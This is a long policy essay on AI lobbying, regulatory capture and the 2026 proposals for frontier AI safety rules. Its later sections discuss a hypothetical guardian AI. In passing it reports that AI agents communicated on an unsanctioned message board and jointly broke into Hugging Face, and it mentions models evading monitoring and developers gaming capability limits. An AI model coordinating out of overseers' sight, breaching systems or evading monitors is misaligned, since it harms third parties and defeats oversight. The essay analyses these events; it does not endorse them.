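Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers meant little when a training run cost a billion dollars. These views, from people who had no frontier model to sell, are some evidence against the popular version of the capture charge.

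Another interviewee said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while competitors have to catch up. This subtler advantage fits the later state laws well. Several experts also worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation. That happened with SB 53, though a legislature with little technical knowledge might sensibly start from something a company had tried.

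Seventeen interviews, some with people the researchers already knew of, can't show how common a practice is. The counts record how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changed a policy. Showing interviewees a list probably also prompted some answers. The researchers looked only for harmful influence, so the study can't show how often companies gave officials good advice. It also reflects only early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047. One expert thought donations were not yet a dominant channel but probably would become one, which was a good forecast.

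To counter these channels of influence, Wei and colleagues want governments and civil society to have their own technical experts, with funding that doesn't come from AI companies. They also recommend disclosure of lobbyists' meetings, stricter rules on officials who leave to work for industry, and a bigger role for outside groups before anyone drafts a bill. Most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought little could be done about officials who simply admire technology executives. The researchers call their proposals preliminary. Independent expertise looks the most useful for a licensing agency, because an agency that can test a model itself has less need to rely on the company's claims.

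### Staff, research and friendly groups

In 2023 *Politico* reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI. Congress is short of technical staff, so the funding met a need. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that companies might simply want rules that work, since badly designed ones are bad for business. Another said that technical staff made congressional offices less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. That may be because these staff understand the technology better, but the effect also gives companies a reason to fund them.

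*Politico* had raised a similar concern that autumn about the other side of the debate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was supporting AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and critics said the network was pushing officials to worry about distant catastrophes in ways that suited the leading companies. Horizon replied that it didn't ask its fellows to promote particular policies. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have started because of the investment. But officials who took advice from a fellow would still have wanted to know who funded that fellow.

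People also move between government and industry. Tony Samp, one of OpenAI's early outside lobbyists, had been a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, the sponsor of the CREATE AI Act. This probably helped OpenAI get a hearing, although the bill was meant to give academics more computing power, which would be an unlikely way to shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues mention a senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. One of the two was Bill Gates, who had left Microsoft's board in 2020, so the example is less serious than it sounds. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI was hiring lobbyists from Meta, TikTok and Google.

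Companies can also act through groups with other names. A California filing by OpenAI (2026) lists the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which OpenAI sponsored. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* names OpenAI as a partner of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 more strongly than OpenAI did in its own letter. The Chamber says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and OpenAI may have disagreed with this one. A legislator who counted the two groups' letters as independent opinions would still have overestimated how much evidence there was.

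Researchers depend on AI companies too, often because universities can't afford the computers. One academic told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large share of them had. Those ties evidently hadn't stopped them from criticising the industry, but they show how hard it would be to staff a licensing agency with experts who had never depended on a company it licensed.

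## Anthropic and OpenAI ask for binding rules, June to December 2026

Lobbying forms reveal little about what a company wants a law to do, but in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described in writing the binding rules they were asking Congress to place on the most capable models. By December, members of Congress had three proposals of their own, and comparing these with the companies' requests makes it easier to see what the companies had left out.

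### Anthropic's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are built or run badly. He wanted the United States to treat such models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. A third-party evaluator would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The evaluators could belong to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

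This went further than anything Anthropic had asked for since Amodei's Senate testimony in 2023, but it stopped short of both a licence and pre-release approval. Developers would not need a permit to train a model, and once they had completed the tests they could release it without the government's consent, though the government could block the release. The difference matters most when officials are slow, because a tested model could presumably go on sale unless they stopped it, whereas an airliner has to wait for certification.

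Amodei gave no figure for the threshold. His proposal could have hurt Anthropic considerably, because his main example of a dangerous model was the company's own Mythos, which he cited as proof that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. A government with the power he described might well have used it on Anthropic first. Altman's 2023 plan, by contrast, would have exempted GPT-4. I think Amodei's proposal is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, though the government was already starting to control releases that month with far fewer safeguards. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic had particular reason to want during its legal fight with the Defense Department.

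Amodei explained why he had previously asked for less. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might miss the worst of them. He had also learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that requirements of little value could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence for better ones.

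That is a reasonable account of 2024 and 2025, but it leaves out July 2023, when Amodei told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Anthropic's demands weakened and then grew stronger again, roughly in step with what was politically possible. OpenAI's followed the same pattern, though Anthropic's weakest demands were stronger than OpenAI's. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law.

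### OpenAI's request of 9 September

In March 2025 Chris Lehane signed the paper in which OpenAI offered the government "purely voluntary" cooperation. Eighteen months later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development and accessed protected data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

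The headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) fits the contrast with March 2025, but OpenAI's position had begun to change by June, when it published a blueprint for a "durable federal framework" centred on compulsory evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on that term. Without a definition, even mandatory provisions could require little of developers.

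In September OpenAI asked for binding rules, but not for licensing. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed a compulsory safety evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's demands. But Lehane described that step only as something OpenAI had done itself, before its new model Astra went into wider use inside the company. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he didn't ask for them to have the power to refuse a release. The bars could be stricter than a licence if somebody enforced them, but he didn't say who would. OpenAI's reversal did not extend to federal approval, which Altman had pressed lawmakers to reject in June.

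The rules would cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. Lehane also warned against turning frontier safety policy into a policy on open-weight models "by another name", since most of those models competed on things like cost and control. In 2023 open-weight developers had good reason to fear that a falling threshold would eventually cover their models. A company hoping to use safety law against free competitors would hardly have volunteered Lehane's reassurance, although an open model that reached the frontier would presumably come under the rules.

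OpenAI could easily afford the audits, and it already did much of the monitoring. The duty to notify victims was less comfortable for the company, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the same post Lehane endorsed four California bills. By his description, SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards. Only the fourth, SB 1119, put direct duties on a company like OpenAI, by requiring age checks, parental controls and audits for chatbots that act as companions to children. All four had already passed the legislature, and according to Stanciuc, Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills,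 and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

A better test came on 15 September, when Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would make the largest developers submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The support carries some weight because the bill had a text and OpenAI would have been among the first companies it bound, but OpenAI remained free to oppose the parts it had not endorsed.

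OpenAI's Lehane called his approach "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards that Congress later adopts. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was working to preempt those same state laws. Brockman's donations are his own, but legislators could reasonably have wondered whether to believe Lehane or Brockman.

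### The two essays on pace

On 12 September, three days after Lehane's post, Amodei called for developers to slow the rate at which they made models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, had investigated the break-in and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

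His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second depended on its rivals.

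On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Its five principles were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

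Neither essay proposes a licence, but a speed limit could restrict a company more than a licence would, because it could apply even when every model had passed its tests. It would cover only frontier developers. How much it would restrict Anthropic is harder to judge. As one of the leaders, Anthropic would reach a limit early, yet Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have meant only that no company would lose ground by being careful, but the sentence is also consistent with wanting to keep Anthropic's lead.

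Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure this.

### The antitrust exemption

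Competitors can't simply agree to slow down, because American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output especially harshly. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cut-price engineering. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

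The obvious support is an exemption from antitrust law, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for one a ruse. They thought developers could hold properly structured safety talks without it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a November debate on the same question. One position was that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. That is probably right for sharing test results or writing standards, but much less certain for an agreement to delay better products, which pacing requires.

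Such an agreement could also be very profitable. Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release, as Dean Ball noted in *What Should Be Done*, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $3 billion a month until rivals release something better, and nothing after that. Average profit per month would be

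everyone releases every five months: (5 × $3bn − $10bn) ÷ 5 = $1bn

everyone releases every eight months: (8 × $3bn − $10bn) ÷ 8 = $1.75bn

one company waits eight months and its rivals don't: (5 × $3bn − $10bn) ÷ 8 = $0.63bn

Slowing down together raises everybody's profit by three-quarters, while slowing down alone costs a company more than a third of its own. A cartel and a group of frightened engineers would therefore ask for the same exemption. (The example assumes that customers wouldn't move to Chinese or open-weight models during the longer wait, and that better models don't bring in new customers. If either is wrong, pacing pays less.)

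The terms would be better evidence of the companies' motives than the request is. If the limit applied to how fast each company could improve, a challenger six months behind would stay six months behind, but if it applied only to how capable the best model could be, the challenger could catch up while the leader waited. A company that wanted the time only for safety work should accept officials at the meetings and an exemption that expires and does not cover any discussion of prices and customers.

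Congress could also avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies obeying a statute don't need a private agreement. Amodei moved towards this in his November essay by including pace in his principles for legislation. So "ruse" seems too strong for his version, but Hanley and Rao are right that an open-ended exemption would be a bad way to start.

### The White House accord

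President Trump preferred a promise. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
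- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility".

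Signing the accord required little of the companies, so the signatures are weak evidence of any company's motives. The accord's third layer resembles the audits that OpenAI had endorsed, and Anthropic had already promised outsiders more access than it required. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They evidently thought they could do so without an antitrust exemption, which supports the view that only a joint slowdown would need one.

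The accord may have made binding rules less likely, because the administration could cite it as an alternative. If so, it helped companies that wanted to avoid regulation more than those that wanted to use regulation against rivals. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice the year before, also signed the accord.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

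The proposals differ considerably. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

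| Question | What the companies asked for | What the proposals would do |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Anthropic: the government, for four named risks. OpenAI: no such power in its September request | The government, under all three; MONITOR also requires its approval in advance |
| Who checks the developer? | Anthropic: third-party evaluators, some of them embedded. OpenAI: independent assessors | FRONTIER: independent auditors. SAFE AI: embedded government evaluators |
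| Is there a limit on pace? | Anthropic: yes, in law. OpenAI: shared criteria for slowing or stopping | SAFE AI: yes, if the government requires one |
| What happens to state laws? | Anthropic: states may mostly go further. OpenAI: states should act until Congress does | Stronger state laws survive |
| Who pays for harm? | Anthropic: developers at fault, as under existing law. OpenAI: not addressed in September | SAFE AI: developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

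MONITOR comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023, and to the prior approval that he told Senator Cruz in 2025 would be "disastrous". An endorsement from OpenAI would therefore be much better evidence of concern than its support for audits. SAFE AI comes closest to Amodei's two essays, but with two additions that would burden Anthropic. Its evaluators would answer to the government, and its liability rule specifically covers the kind of accident that happened in July. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Amodei had put the danger of an internet-wide takeover 6 to 12 months away, so anyone who shares his fears should find that delay alarming.

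### The critics of 2026

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor known for her work on corruption and monopoly, objects that a bespoke regime would let AI companies escape ordinary law. OpenAI asked for protection from liability and state laws in its March 2025 paper, which gives her objection some support. In November, California used ordinary law to sue OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A federal statute that treated compliance as a defence might have weakened that case.

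Anthropic has answered this objection better than OpenAI has. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Lehane took neither position in September. A law specific to AI need not replace ordinary law, but Teachout's objection is a good reason to read the clauses on preemption and liability first.

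Timothy Carney complained in the *Washington Examiner* that the big companies had no need to capture rules they had created. The companies did try to write the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal that it planned to support with substantial money. But MONITOR goes further on approval than either company asked, and all three proposals include a power to block releases, which OpenAI did not ask for in September. SAFE AI does look a good deal like Amodei's plan. He may have influenced the draft, or people worried about the same accident may just have thought of the same remedies.

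Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a much smaller developer, warns of harm to smaller rivals. Cohere has an interest in this view, as OpenAI and Anthropic have in the opposite one. The high thresholds address part of his objection by exempting companies well below the frontier from audits. But Lehane wanted the frontier laboratories to develop voluntary standards together, and business customers might come to expect every supplier to meet standards that small developers had no part in writing. A limit on each company's rate of improvement would be worse for a company like Cohere if it ever grew enough for the limit to apply.

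In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected to letting Amodei act on it, since Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

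Karpf was right about the voluntary evaluators. But Amodei had asked governments to require other companies to have them, and his November outline included them in legislation, so Karpf's argument supports a stronger version of the proposal. Karpf's claim that morality and self-interest *cannot* align seems too strong, since they sometimes do, as when an airline maintains its engines. But outsiders can't tell how a company will behave when the two conflict.

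The Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, organised a more hostile statement on 18 November. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and faulted it for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

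This differs from the usual charge of regulatory capture, since many of the signatories think the danger is real and want Anthropic to take it more seriously. It also complicates the bootleggers-and-Baptists account, because here an organisation of moral advocates was trying to make Anthropic, the supposed bootlegger, less respectable just before its share offering.

### What the companies gave up

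Both companies attributed their new positions to events, which is plausible. The July break-in can explain Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but not Anthropic's June proposal, for which he cited Mythos. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it, and disclosed that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. A company interested only in its reputation might have blamed its rival instead.

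The break-in gave OpenAI good reason to become more worried and good reason to ask for moderate rules before somebody imposed harsh ones, so it supports both explanations about equally. Two days before November's midterm elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a policy push for afterwards and predicted that AI companies would face a harsher Washington. According to Basu, the New York Times had revealed on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. That makes it hard to believe that safety had been the company's steady priority, though people who have ignored one warning often take the next more seriously.

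A company's sacrifices are more convincing evidence of its motives than its explanations. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a real sacrifice, because outsiders with an employee's access may find things the company would rather keep quiet. Euronews reported that OpenAI delayed Astra over cybersecurity concerns, and delay is expensive because so much of a model's income arrives in its first months. But the government was also reviewing Astra, so some of the delay may not have been voluntary. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who has no model to sell, thought that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes didn't, and sometimes had no choice. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is evidence against it, because it had promised to make that sacrifice alone.

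People who own no shares in Anthropic, such as Mowshowitz, also supported these rules. He strongly agreed with Amodei on liability and on opposing broad preemption, but considered Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

The share offerings are weaker evidence of regulatory capture than critics suggest. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion, but also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning proves little, because a prospectus has to disclose risks. But investors would be paying for rapid growth, so asking Congress to limit the pace of progress shortly before a sale is unlikely to raise the price, unless investors expect the limit to protect Anthropic's margins.

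Karpf thought that Amodei would have postponed Anthropic's offering if he had been sufficiently worried. Altman did postpone OpenAI's until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Karpf's test would make OpenAI the more sincere of the two companies, which few people who have followed its record since 2023 would believe. Postponing an offering is not much of a sacrifice for a company that can raise the money elsewhere.

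### How the dispute had changed since 2023

In 2023 people mostly argued about whether the danger existed. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had attacked another company without being told to, and critics such as Karpf and the Center for AI Safety were mostly asking who should control the response. Sacks still thought self-regulation was enough, but the president he advised had asked companies, in an accord he signed, to stop their models from hacking people.

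The requests had also changed since 2023. Altman's licence would have applied to models that nobody yet sold, while the tests and audits proposed in 2026 would apply to products already earning billions or to their immediate successors. Anthropic now asked for more than it had then, while OpenAI asked for less, because it no longer wanted releases to require government permission.

The leading companies were also more united than in 2023, when Google and Meta both opposed OpenAI's plan. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described September's agreement among the major laboratories as a rare moment, and according to Karpf, both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Agreement among rivals makes a slowdown more feasible, but it also makes a cartel easier to organise. Andreessen's 2023 fear of a "government-protected cartel" fits a private agreement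 on pace much better than it fitted the licence Altman proposed.

Anthropic's market position had changed more than OpenAI's. Anthropic was a challenger when it first asked for compulsory tests in 2023 and a leader when it asked for them again in 2026. A company that wanted regulation only to protect a lead would have had little reason to ask in 2023. This argument does not apply to limits on pace, which Anthropic began asking for only once it was ahead.

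## What the record suggests about a guardian AI whose builders define the danger

The licensing dispute was about a government agency, but some writers have imagined giving part of such an agency's work to an AI. A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable system that would have limited authority to prevent certain catastrophes and would otherwise leave people alone. Its rules, like the licensing rules proposed in 2023, would probably come largely from people who build AI.

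### Where the idea comes from

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a "Sysop" (system operator), an AI that would run the physical world roughly as an operating system runs a computer. It would let people do as they liked with what was theirs and stop them from violating each other's rights. Yudkowsky thought a well-made superintelligence might choose this role, but did not offer it as a blueprint. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals, and "genie" for one that carries out a command and waits for the next. A guardian would be a sovereign with unusually narrow goals.

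The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closest to a design with his "AI Nanny", a "powerful yet limited" AI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely. His 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* gives it mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, it would also control humanity's robots. Built-in inhibitions would keep it from changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence or acting against what people want. It would hand over control to another AI at a set time.

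Any such system needs a list of threats, a threshold for acting and a set of exemptions. Goertzel's list of threats includes any new technology that would hinder the nanny. This item is hard to leave out, because a guardian that a rival AI can switch off is useless, but it is also a more complete barrier to entry than any George Stigler found in trucking or air travel. Whoever built the first guardian would face no competing guardian until the handover.

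According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe nanny AI would require solving most of the problems of making any advanced AI safe. If they are right, developers can't build a safe guardian as a stopgap while most of those problems remain unsolved.

The leading companies have not proposed a guardian AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman agree handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". Amodei, though, expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. Those defences would fall well short of a guardian, but someone would still have to decide what they should treat as an attack.

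### OpenAI's choice of yardstick

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how much can depend on such a technical decision. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman endorsed the measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post in which they proposed agreed limits on AI capability.

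Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for a text of n tokens

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

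Pachocki put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. He wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47, and would be roughly 50 per cent when the further abilities appeared. These increases are small compared with the changes in ability, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even if developers could measure loss precisely, a limit of, say, 0.72 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins.

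Perplexity still has advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) noted that it had remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also avoids a weakness of computing power, the usual measure in 2023. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that covered only models above that threshold, the example in *Frontier AI Regulation*, would have missed them.

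Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say in OpenAI's proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

The choice of perplexity doesn't look like an attempt to spare OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but had improved enormously since. A limit on perplexity would hardly have constrained OpenAI in that earlier period, but by November 2026 it would have restricted the kind of progress OpenAI was making fastest.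 Publishing the figures also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, as Pachocki acknowledged.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

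He used OpenAI's models to show this. The table gives their approximate losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. The two limits are invented. One stops any model with a loss below 0.89, and the other stops any model that scores above 140.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Stopped by the loss limit? | Stopped by the score limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
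| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would stop only GPT-4.5, while the score limit would let it through and stop the two models that scored higher. If one company had built GPT-4.5 and another had built o3, the choice between two reasonable measures would have decided which company had to wait. This could happen without either company acting in bad faith, since researchers tend to trust the measure they use every day.

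Kaplan also thought that developers could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Even without cheating, two developers could get different scores for equally good predictions. In the three-token example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. If another developer's software split the same text into six tokens and its model gave the text the same probability, the perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2 instead of 4. The second model would look much better even though it predicted the text no better. Developers could correct for this, but they would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI had used its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

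Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is more credible because this was awkward for Anthropic to disclose.

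Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some independent evidence on how much a limit would miss. Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models (range 35 to 75 per cent). At that rate, a frontier that would otherwise gain 10 points a year on the capability index would still gain about 5 under a limit. Ivanov warned that the result might not apply to closed models, particularly once developers had a strong reason to look for other ways to improve.

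Alongside loss, Kaplan preferred to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. His disagreement with Pachocki was narrower than it looked, because Pachocki had also wanted limits based on "other measurements". It is also not clear that Anthropic was trying to protect its own pretraining, since it had just delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. The two curves cannot show which company would reach a given loss limit first, because each company used its own data and units.

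### How far a guardian resembles a licensing agency

The licensing record can show how people tend to write rules about technology they are building themselves, but only under laws and public scrutiny that a guardian's builders might not face. It can't show how a guardian would behave or whether anybody could make one safe, because none exists.

The most obvious similarity is that outsiders depend on the builders' expertise. They could discuss OpenAI's losses only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Anyone reviewing a guardian AI would also need its builders' test results, and probably their help in understanding them.

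Builders also set thresholds with their own products in mind, as when Altman proposed a licence in 2023 that would not have covered GPT-4. A guardian AI will itself be very dangerous. The people who write its rules can't tell it to treat itself as a threat and shut itself down, so the first exemption they write would have to be for the guardian.

The risks that builders leave off the list are harder to see. Mowshowitz argued that Amodei must believe skill and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptably small, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely. He may well mean it, but a company that depends on that belief is badly placed to notice if it is false. The four risks in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal also leave out the risk that a developer uses its own models to gain power over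 everyone else. A guardian AI would make that risk much larger, and its builders would be the least inclined to list it.

The differences mostly make a guardian more worrying. People can sue an agency, and legislators can amend its powers or cut its budget. California's legislature removed the auditor's certificate from SB 1047 before passing it, and Anthropic's withdrawn models were back on sale after 19 days. Goertzel included two substitutes for such correction. People could prompt the nanny to reinterpret its goals, and it would give up control on a fixed date. But somebody would have to decide who could prompt it, and its builders would have to choose the date years in advance, without knowing whether the danger would be over by then. If either decision was wrong, people could not appeal to a court with power over the guardian.

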